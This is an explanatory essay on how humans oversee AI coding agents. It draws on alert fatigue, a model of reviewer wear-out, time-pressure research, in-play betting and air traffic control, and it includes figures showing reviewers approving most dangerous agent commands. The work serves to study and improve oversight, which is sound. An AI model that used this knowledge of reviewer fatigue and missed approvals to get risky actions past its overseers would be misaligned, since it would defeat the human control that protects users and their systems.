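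People who look less closely at a warning may still make good decisions, so the other experiment measured what people did. Over three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Their instructions were to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on these first. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76%.

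Workload is a poor explanation for this decline, because students saw fewer than five warnings a day. False alarms are also a poor explanation, because more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission. Students may have become bored with the chore or noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but this would have affected both groups, so the gap of 21 percentage points between them is good evidence of habituation. The gap probably didn't arise because flashing or zooming attracts more attention even when it isn't new, since the group with changing warnings did no better at the start. That group's 11-point decline could be due to boredom, seeing no harm from risky apps, or habituation.

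### Overridden drug alerts

Medical software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and overdue care. Earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. To find out why, Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

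Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). It was a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, so workload alone does not explain the overrides, but having to divide their attention among several warnings in one visit might.

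The effect of repeated reminders is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This could be habituation, but a clinician who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has good reason to dismiss the same suggestion again.

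If people habituate to reminders, they should respond well to a new one and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and responses may have fallen because many of these patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and even a new one may have looked like all the others. Embi and Leonard (2012) did find that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

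Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders, but they did not judge which overrides were mistakes, so their results don't show whether clinicians missed more of the important ones. Override rates can also be misleading when a hospital removes alerts. Simpao and colleagues (2014), another study they cite, found that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Pharmacists may have started paying more attention, but removing alerts can lower the rate by itself. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading any more carefully.

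The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats high override rates and the shift to quick, shallow judgment as one phenomenon. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported losing more vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. Nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts or less useful alerts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of alerts either.

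A warning's timing also affects whether people pay attention to it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

Clinicians tune out some kinds of warning more than others, which general exhaustion would not explain. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, at one hospital, mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The mandatory alerts may have succeeded partly because they left the prescriber less choice.

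### Which studies can tell the causes apart

To isolate one cause, an experiment has to change it while holding the other two constant.

| Cause | What to change | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | How the warnings look | Their number and the share that are real |
| Workload | How many warnings or other tasks a person has at once | How the warnings look and the share that are real |
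| Sensible response to false warnings | The share that are real | Their number and how they look |

The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues isolates habituation. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is suited to studying the effect of false warnings. Its participants judged simulated security alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The useful question is whether the two groups differ in the share of real alarms they catch and the share of false ones they wrongly accept. How often people are right when they call an alarm real isn't enough, because that changes with the share of false alarms even if their judgment stays the same. If someone catches 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, the alarms they call real will be real 80% of the time when half of all alarms are false, but only 39% of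 the time when 86% are.

Clinical records and browser data come from real decisions, but the causes tend to vary together in them, as they do in Anthropic's experiment. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had seen the same kind of box many times, had done more work and had better reason to expect the next command to be harmless. Under a standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the odds, the chance that the next prompt is bad is 1 in n + 2 after n harmless ones, or 14% after five and 2% after 50. That drop is a good reason to read less carefully, but not to approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it. Yan found no higher catch rate among people who saw fewer prompts, so lowering the volume doesn't always help.

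### A model of a reviewer who wears out

Showing a person more actions gives them more chances to catch a bad one but may make each check worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for coding agents. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability r, meaning their chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews l they have done:

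r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity and r_min is the minimum reliability, which Turan sets at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, and then reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. At the 50th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50%. From the 65th review onward, it stays at 20%.

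Turan applied the formula to 125 example actions, mostly chosen to be difficult. Sending few of them to the person lets through the dangerous actions that the guard misjudges. Sending many lets through those that the worn-out person approves. In the simulation, the best policy was somewhere in between:

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending all |
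|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the curve, so this shows only what would happen if people wore out in this way. Turan acknowledges that only a study with people could establish the curve's shape.

The perfect start is clearly unrealistic, since even fairly fresh reviewers caught only about 17% of bad actions in Anthropic's test and 60% in Yan's. If every point on the curve with a capacity of 25 is multiplied by 0.6, sending the reviewer 64% of actions lets through about 65% of the danger, and sending everything lets through about 74%. With a multiplier of 0.17, the figures are 90% and 93%. Sending fewer actions is still better, but the advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points with a perfect start to 3 with the 0.17 multiplier, where the reviewer's poor judgment at the start is a much bigger problem than the decline.

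The evidence on how steeply the catch rate falls is mixed. Anthropic's late testers had a catch rate about 30% of the early testers' rate, which is within the range the formula gives after 50 reviews, but the two rates came from different people. Students who saw unchanging phone warnings kept 63% of their initial catch rate after about 70 warnings, while the formula gives only 20%. Their warnings were spread over three weeks, so they could recover overnight, and the formula doesn't account for rest.

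The model also leaves out a sensible response to false warnings, which is to look less closely when few actions are dangerous. In the model, a harmless action tires the reviewer as much as a dangerous one. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use, where perhaps one prompt in a hundred deserves refusal. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about them.

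The result depends heavily on the order of the actions. In the formula, an extra review can do harm only if it comes before a dangerous action, because the person is then more worn out when they reach that action. If the person reviewed the riskiest actions first, sending more could never let more dangerous ones through. The extra actions would join the end of the queue, where even a worn-out reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous ones. With perfect sorting and a capacity of 25, the person would review the 83 dangerous actions first and let 37% of them through, however many harmless ones followed.

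A guard's risk scores would not rank actions perfectly, but they could still help someone reviewing finished work, who can start with the riskiest parts while still fresh. A person approving actions live has little chance to do this, because the actions arrive in the order the agent needs them.

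## How time pressure changes judgment, with evidence from in-play betting

People who review an AI agent's actions live often decide quickly, either because they face a deadline, such as a command that will finish in half a second, or because they want to get back to their own work. Hurrying usually leads to more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A simple mathematical model describes how the number of extra mistakes depends on how good the evidence is and what the person expects to see.

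### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes how a person chooses between two answers, such as "allow" and "refuse". The person gathers evidence bit by bit, and the running total moves along a line between the two answers. On average it moves toward the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift, but random noise of size s pushes it in both directions. The person answers when the total reaches one of two bounds, which lie at distance a on either side of the middle. If noise carries the total to the wrong bound first, the person makes a mistake.

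*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains the model's drift and bound. The drift is high when the two cases are easy to tell apart and low when they are ambiguous or the person is distracted. The bound represents caution. People can partly control it, and they lower it when told to be quick.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the error rate and the average decision time. For a person who starts in the middle, they amount to:

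P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. As accuracy rises, each further gain takes more time. If v and s are both 1, a person with a bound of 1 is right in 88% of decisions and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Lowering the bound to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 and accuracy to 73%. Raising it to 2 increases the average time to 1.93 and accuracy to 98%.

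Hurrying can therefore be sensible. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures performance as the number of correct decisions per unit of time, including the delay before the next decision begins. With a delay of 1, a person with a bound of 1 makes 0.50 correct decisions per unit of time, and one with a bound of 0.5 makes 0.59. A developer with a long queue of mostly harmless prompts has a similar reason to be less careful. But this measure counts only the time a mistake wastes, so it is wrong for cases where a mistake deletes a customer database.

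Extra time also doesn't help when the display carries no evidence. If v is zero, the person is right half the time whatever the bound, and the average decision takes a²/s², so doubling the bound quadruples the time without improving accuracy. If v is 0.1, raising the bound from 1 to 2 increases the time from about 1.0 to 3.9 but raises accuracy only from 55% to 60%. A reviewer who can see a script's name but not what it does is in roughly this position. Better evidence helps far more. For a hurried person with a bound of 0.5, doubling the drift from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 73% to 88% and makes the average decision slightly faster.

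### A head start for approval

Someone who has just approved forty harmless prompts probably starts the next decision closer to approving than to rejecting. Myers and colleagues interpret a starting point closer to one bound as a bias toward that answer, which can develop when the answer is much more common or better rewarded. The person then needs less evidence to approve.

Srivastava and colleagues' formulas also cover this case. The table below applies them to an invented reviewer, with v and s both set to 1. A head start of 0.4 means the reviewer begins as if they had already gathered 0.4 units of evidence for approval.

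| Bound | Head start toward approval | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Mean time on a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | None | 73% | 27% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 71% | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 21% | 3.5% | 0.11 |

Without a head start toward approval, hurrying increases both kinds of error equally: approving bad actions and rejecting acceptable ones. With a head start, hurrying hardly changes how the reviewer treats acceptable actions, but the share of bad actions caught falls from 71% to 21%. Hurrying lowers the bound from 1 to 0.5, so the same head start covers 80% of the distance to approval instead of 40%, and a little noise is enough to complete the approval before the evidence against it builds up. If 1% of actions were bad, hurrying would raise the reviewer's overall approval rate only from 95% to 96%.

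A head start can be reasonable. In this model, 0.4 units of evidence correspond to odds of about 2.2 to 1. If 99 of every 100 actions are acceptable, the matching head start is 2.3, which exceeds a bound of 1. A reviewer who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would then approve everything without looking. Looking is worthwhile only because a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm.

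These percentages are illustrations rather than predictions, because psychologists built the model to describe well-trained people making rapid choices between two responses, such as whether a string of letters is a word. Someone reading a shell command doesn't gather evidence steadily. They may learn nothing useful until one option at the end of the line, or stop to look something up. The usual account also assumes that hurrying changes only the bound, but *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes results from simple choices that don't fit that assumption. Besides gathering less evidence, hurried people may gather it differently.

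### Taking AI advice against the clock

Experiments with AI advice are closer to the reviewer's task because people have to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had online participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and the rules for working out the best medicine, so participants could solve every puzzle without the AI. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked but wasn't the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

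In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that suggested 60 seconds per alien, though they could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out. One group never saw the AI's recommendation, another saw it along with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a mixture of the three.

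| When the AI's answer appeared | Clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Agreement with flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 86 | 66% | |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 51% | |
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

People who saw the AI's answer with the puzzle agreed with flawed advice 18 percentage points more often when they also saw the clocks. "Flawed" includes medicines that worked but weren't the best, so not all of this agreement would have harmed a patient. Their accuracy fell by only three points, because most of the advice was good and the second-best medicines earned half credit. If only 1% of the advice were bad and agreement with it rose by the same 18 points, accuracy would fall by less than 0.2 points.

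A permission prompt resembles the version in which the AI's answer came with the puzzle, because the reviewer sees what the agent wants to do before forming a view. Requiring people to answer first may protect them somewhat from flawed advice. Among people who saw the clocks, those who answered first agreed with it less often, but took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Swaroop and colleagues also looked at hurried participants in the mixed group who were especially prone to following flawed advice. On hard puzzles, these people scored 55% when the AI's answer came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this was an exploratory analysis of a small group.

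The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no clear effect. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. They agreed with flawed advice 56% of the time with clocks and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had finished a block with clocks kept answering quickly after the clocks disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike and suggests that hurrying became a habit within minutes. If the same happens with permission prompts, a developer who rushed through them before a deadline may keep rushing when there is plenty of time.

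Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial reasoning and counting questions, then see an AI's suggestion and give a final answer. They varied the time limits for the first and final answers separately. People mostly kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. Less time for the first answer had different effects on the two tasks.

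These results are compatible if hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first. Psychologists call the pull of an initial answer anchoring, and time pressure can strengthen it by leaving people less time to adjust. Hurried people would then follow the AI more often when it answers first, and keep their own answer more often when they answer first. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, however, participants who answered first agreed with flawed advice slightly more often under time pressure. This may be because they had to rush their first answers too, which could have made those answers easier to abandon.

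Newer studies mostly find the same thing, though their effects are modest. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which studied AI assistance in pathology, participants estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images with and without a time limit. Their average reliance on the AI, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), was 0.49 without the limit and 0.55 with it. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. If this holds more widely, asking hurried reviewers how confident they are will not reveal that they are relying more on the AI.

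*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compared time pressure with the threat of losing money. Under time pressure, people became worse at adopting good advice when their own answer was wrong and at resisting bad advice when their own answer was right. People who stood to lose money also used the advice less well and were less accurate overall, even though they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice.

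All of these participants had reason to expect errors. Swaroop and colleagues' AI gave flawed advice 40% of the time, whereas perhaps one permission prompt in a hundred deserves refusal. A developer would therefore expect to approve more often than these participants did, and hurrying might cause more missed errors than it did here.

### Prices before and during a match

People who bet on sports risk their own money, whereas laboratory participants have little to lose. They can bet before a match, with days to think, or while it is under way, which is called in-play betting. In-play betting makes up about 40% of the total (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026, *Integrity at Stake*). The result settles every bet within hours, so researchers can check people's judgments against what happened. A soccer goal is also important news that reaches everyone at a known moment.

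Betting odds imply a probability. Odds of 4.00 pay four times the stake, so the bet breaks even if the team wins 25% of the time. Bookmakers set their own odds and build in a profit margin, while on a betting exchange customers bet against one another and their offers set the odds. If bettors judge a goal correctly, the probability implied by the odds just after it should be accurate on average. If they react too little, the scoring team's implied probability should keep rising, and if they react too much, it should fall back.

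In *Testing the Efficiency of Markets in the 2002 World Cup*, Gil and Levitt (2007) examined trades on the exchange Intrade. Prices moved sharply after goals, but there was some evidence that they kept rising for another 10 to 15 minutes, as if bettors had reacted too little at first. Gil and Levitt call the evidence on the market's efficiency mixed. The market also had few trades, so the last recorded price may be out of date just because nobody has traded since the goal.

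Debnath, Pennock and colleagues (2003) studied 34 soccer markets from the same World Cup and 18 basketball markets. They found that prices followed events in the games closely and, on average, approached the correct result as the game went on.

A leading team's chances improve with every minute in which nobody else scores, so its price can keep rising after a goal even if bettors reacted to the goal immediately. Croxson and Reade (2013), in *Information and efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying goals scored just before half-time. Play then stops for 15 minutes, so nothing on the field should move the price. Any steady drift during the break would suggest that bettors had misjudged the goal and were correcting themselves. Croxson and Reade concluded that prices updated "swiftly and fully".

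This is unusually close to a direct comparison of quick and slower judgment. Bettors had the same news at the start and end of the break, but by the end they had had another fifteen minutes to think, and the market corrected little in that time. Quick judgments can be as good as considered ones when a market combines them, at least for simple news that thousands of people understand.

However, an average over many goals can hide opposite errors that partly cancel. Choi and Hui (2014) looked at how surprising each goal was and, according to a summary by Winkelmann and colleagues, found that bettors on an exchange reacted too little to moderately surprising events and too much to very surprising ones. Both errors disappeared within minutes. Bettors may barely revise their opinion after a favorite scores because they expected the goal, but revise it too far when a team with little hope of winning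 scores because the goal is so striking.

Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022) also found that mispricing was larger when the first goal of a match was more surprising, partly because of a tendency to overvalue favorites. They used Betfair exchange prices from around the time of the goal, according to a University of Reading summary. But they found mispricing before kick-off as well as during play, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

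Pre-match prices are a high standard to compare in-play prices against. An earlier study by Winkelmann and others covered several seasons of Europe's five biggest soccer leagues and found apparent pricing errors barely more often than chance would produce in a perfectly efficient market. Many published betting biases may therefore be accidents of the season or league studied. The same caution applies to in-play studies, which are fewer and often use less data.

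Some in-play betting errors occur even when people have time to think. *The Efficiency of 'In-Play' Australian Rules Football Betting Markets* examined odds at the three breaks in each match of the 2009 season, when people setting or taking odds had a pause to consider them. The odds still undervalued the leading team, increasingly so as the match went on, and simple betting strategies could have profited from this. The study covers only one season, so the profits may not have lasted.

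### Following apparent momentum

The amounts people stake show what they believe more directly than prices do. Michels, Ötting and Langrock (2022), in *Bettors' reaction to match dynamics*, combined one bookmaker's records with detailed data on play in 306 matches of the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league. Bettors favored teams that had looked stronger before the match and teams that were playing better during it. So in-play bettors use real information rather than only reacting to the latest goal.

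In-play bettors may give the latest goal too much weight. *Gambling on Momentum* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2022) looked at Bundesliga matches that reached 1-1. The score is level whichever team scored last, though the team that has just equalized may seem to have momentum. If the order of the goals doesn't matter, bettors should stake similar amounts on two otherwise similar teams.

In 212 matches, bettors put 47% of the money staked in the minute after an equalizer on the team that had just scored and 37% on the other team. Yet the equalizing team went on to win only 27.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the other team, partly because favorites are more likely to take the lead first. After adjusting for the teams' chances before the match and other factors, Ötting and colleagues estimated that bettors staked 36% to 47% more on the team that had just equalized. They found no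 evidence that equalizing made a team more likely to win, and the bookmaker's odds did not depend on who had scored last.

The reported returns for different types of team imply that following the momentum, with equal bets on all 212 equalizing teams, would have lost about 16% of the money staked. A bettor choosing at random would have lost about 7% to the bookmaker's margin. The other nine percentage points could be bad luck, because 58 of the 212 bets won and about six more wins at typical odds would have made up the difference. These returns show that following momentum wasn't profitable, but not that it was much worse than other betting.

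The evidence against real momentum is also imprecise. The estimate is consistent with equalizing doing anything from cutting a team's odds of winning by a third to almost doubling them. The bookmaker's unchanged odds are further evidence against momentum, because a professional with money at risk saw no reason to treat the two teams differently.

Haste probably did not cause the mistake. Bettors still staked more on the equalizing team three minutes after the goal, although three minutes is not long. Ötting and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of American football by Paul and others, in which people betting before games favored teams on a winning streak, even though they had days to decide. Belief in momentum may be an ordinary mistake that people have more chances to act on in live betting. If so, giving them longer to think would not remove it.

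### From bettors to overseers

Surprise can distort quick judgment in both directions, and this is the lesson that carries over best to judging AI agents. An overseer may dismiss a mildly odd action because it nearly fits what they expected, and overreact to a harmless one that looks alarming. Players in scalex.dev's game made both mistakes when they approved a familiar-looking command that sent data to an outside server and blocked a routine cleanup command that looked destructive. The betting evidence makes a similar pattern plausible among people with money at stake, but it concerns reactions to goals in matches, not to an agent's commands.

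The good performance of betting prices is much less reassuring, because a market combines many judgments, while a developer who answers a permission prompt alone has nobody to correct the answer. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their errors independently, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. Markets also give more influence to people who stake more, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. A few fast and skillful traders could therefore produce an accurate price within seconds while most bettors are still confused.

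Bettors can also choose their bets. Someone who doesn't understand what a goal means for a match can wait or stay out, so the money comes from people who think they do understand. Overseers have to answer whatever the agent asks, including questions about systems they have never used. They can refuse an action when unsure, but refusing an acceptable one delays the work, whereas a bettor loses nothing by skipping a bet.

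Comparing bets made before and during matches also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because a goal both surprises bettors and shortens the time they have to decide. In-play bettors have more information too, because they have watched part of the match. Half-time comes closest to separating these influences, since it gives bettors more time without any new play, and the extra time made little difference to prices. Surprise may therefore matter more than speed, at least when many people are judging. An experiment with individual overseers would have to vary surprise and time pressure separately, by showing expected and unexpected actions with and without a deadline.

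After a goal or a red card, bookmakers stop taking bets while they adjust their odds, so they don't have to rely on quick judgment alone. In the matches that Ötting, Michels and colleagues (2021) analyzed for *The reaction to news in live betting*, betting was closed about 9% of the time. If stopping halfway is safe, a person watching an agent can similarly interrupt it as soon as something looks wrong, then decide whether it was. At a permission prompt, the agent is already waiting, so the reviewer can take time to decide.

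## Watching a process as it runs, from air traffic control to AI agents

A permission prompt stops the agent until a person decides. In live monitoring, the agent keeps working, and the person has to notice a problem, work out what it means and step in without being asked. The person can therefore fail just by not realizing that there was a decision to make. Air traffic controllers have done this kind of work for decades, and researchers have measured how quickly they notice problems.

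### A time budget for stepping in

A monitor prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Time is counted from when the problem first becomes visible, and the time to act includes the time an instruction takes to have an effect. Suppose two aircraft are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 400 knots, which leaves 90 seconds before they meet. The invented figures below compare their controller with a developer who watches a coding agent start to delete the wrong files.

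| | Controller | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 s | 3 s |
| Understand | 10 s | 4 s |
| Act | 30 s | 1 s |
| Total | 60 s | 8 s |
| Time until first harm | 90 s | 0.5 s |

The controller needs 30 seconds to act, which covers the instruction, the pilot's response and the time the aircraft takes to move clear. That leaves 30 seconds to spare, so a controller who looked elsewhere for another 40 seconds would be too late. The developer acts much faster but still cannot save the first file.

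When harm builds up over many actions, a late interruption can still limit it. If the agent deletes two files per second, a developer who stops it after eight seconds loses 16 files. A developer who only glances at the agent's window every five minutes will notice the problem after two and a half minutes on average, when about 300 files are gone. But if a single command erases a database, only a check before the command runs can prevent the harm.

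Even experts can use up most of the time they have to respond before they notice a problem. Crutchfield and colleagues (2021) found that experienced tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board cites these figures in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its report on a 2025 accident near Washington, to explain why controllers can miss a fast-developing conflict.

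### Long watches and rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols sometimes missed echoes on their screens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a test he published in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

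In each half hour of the test, 12 of about 1,800 movements were double steps, a base rate of about 0.7%. This is close to the rough figure of one permission prompt in a hundred that deserves refusal. But the participants had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for, whereas a developer monitoring an agent usually has other work, and a bad action can take many forms.

The decline also takes time to develop, and most stretches of agent work are short. In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A single turn will therefore rarely last long enough for the decline to set in, but someone who watches turns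 all afternoon is more like Mackworth's participants.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and Wolfe and others later found that they also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that rarity mostly makes people more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to recognize one.

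Some of these misses are slips that people notice a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when participants could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later found that this helped much less with more realistic luggage images, so correction seems to work mainly when the target is obvious once seen.

A 30% miss rate is still far below the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers approved. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the testers' result well, and the coding work that competed for their attention probably contributed.

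### Controllers who only monitor

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would stop directing traffic and step in only when a conflict arose. Metzger and Parasuraman tested the idea with 18 controllers in a simulator, in moderate and heavy traffic. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored the aircraft than when they managed them, and heavy traffic also made detection worse.

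A likely reason is that a controller who has just told an aircraft to climb to a certain height knows where it should be and can recognize a deviation, while someone who only monitors must first infer the pilot's plan from the aircraft's movements. Inexperience may also explain part of the difference, since these controllers managed traffic for a living and had little practice at watching pilots manage it themselves.

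Handing a task to an AI agent changes a developer's role in a similar way. Answering permission prompts doesn't fully reverse this change, because the agent still chooses the steps and the developer only accepts or refuses them. A developer who helped write the plan is closer to the active controller, because they can compare each step with what they expected.

Air traffic control includes several different jobs, which limits how far these results generalize. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes that workload and the quality of monitoring probably differ between controllers who work in airport towers, those who handle approaches and those who handle aircraft between airports. It treats both too little work and too much as hazards. A person monitoring an AI agent can face both in the same hour, first waiting while the agent reads files and then having to follow a burst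 of edits.

### False conflict alerts and true ones

Because people miss things, radar systems also warn controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not miss or delay responses to true alerts more often, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often. These results don't fit what many people assume about alert fatigue, which is that controllers who receive more false alerts respond more slowly to true ones, or not at all.

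One reason suggested by the records is that controllers were finding conflicts on their own and using the alert as a backup, since they often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A developer at a permission prompt often has no such independent view of what the agent is doing. If the prompt is the first they hear of an action, they may lose their only chance to stop it once they no longer pay attention to prompts.

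This is evidence against the idea that false warnings always wear people down, but facilities differ in their traffic and staff, and those with more false alerts may also have had more experienced controllers. About half of the alerts were also true, which gives people far more reason to pay attention than prompts that are harmless 99 times in 100. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African system where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. We can't tell from the records that Wickens and colleagues examined how controllers behave when almost every alert is false.

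Student pilots showed the opposite pattern in a laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, in which they performed a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students followed the alerts less often and did better at the flying task. This may have been a sensible trade, since responding to false alerts took time away from flying.

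Estimates of how many conflict alerts are useless vary widely, partly because an alert can be correct and still be useless. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) puts the share at 62% between airports and 44% around them. The NTSB gives 81% to 87%, citing a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and others. The 2007 study also found that when controllers acted on a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Counting those alerts as useless too would raise 44% to 44 + 0.67 × 56, or about 82%, and 62% to about 87%. The two sets of estimates therefore seem to differ mainly in whether they count alerts about conflicts the controller has already acted on.

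### The last 26 seconds before the Potomac collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB reconstructed the final two minutes from radar data and recordings.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. They report it in sight and ask to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agrees. |
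| 26 | The tower's conflict alert starts. |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the crew has the jet in sight. |
| 17 | The controller tells the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a transmit switch and blocks the key words. |
| 15 | The crew reports an aircraft in sight and asks again to keep clear by eye. The controller agrees. |
| 6 | The helicopter's instructor tells the pilot to move left. |
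| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up. |

The controller spoke to the helicopter six seconds after the alert started, even though he was finishing an exchange with another aircraft. He was handling up to 12 aircraft, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. Radar recordings show five separate alerts in the final 18 minutes, enough to make desensitization a reasonable worry. But a six-second response under that load is weak evidence that this controller was desensitized.

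His larger failure was that he then issued no safety alert. According to the NTSB, he should have given both crews the other aircraft's position and told them how to avoid it. If he had started the alert 20 seconds before the collision and taken five seconds to say it, and the jet's crew had needed another five seconds to respond, ten seconds would have been left. Climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, the jet would have gained about 170 feet in that time. There was little time, but the NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted soon enough to avoid the collision.

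He asked a question instead, which takes less mental effort than composing a full alert. He also got the answer he expected. Helicopter crews around the airport routinely offered to keep clear of airplanes by eye, and this had worked so often that controllers relied on it. Close passes were also common. Helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025, a period that includes the accident. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's instructor had not identified the jet when he first reported it in sight. The controller was checking the crew's awareness by asking them, and they did not know they were wrong.

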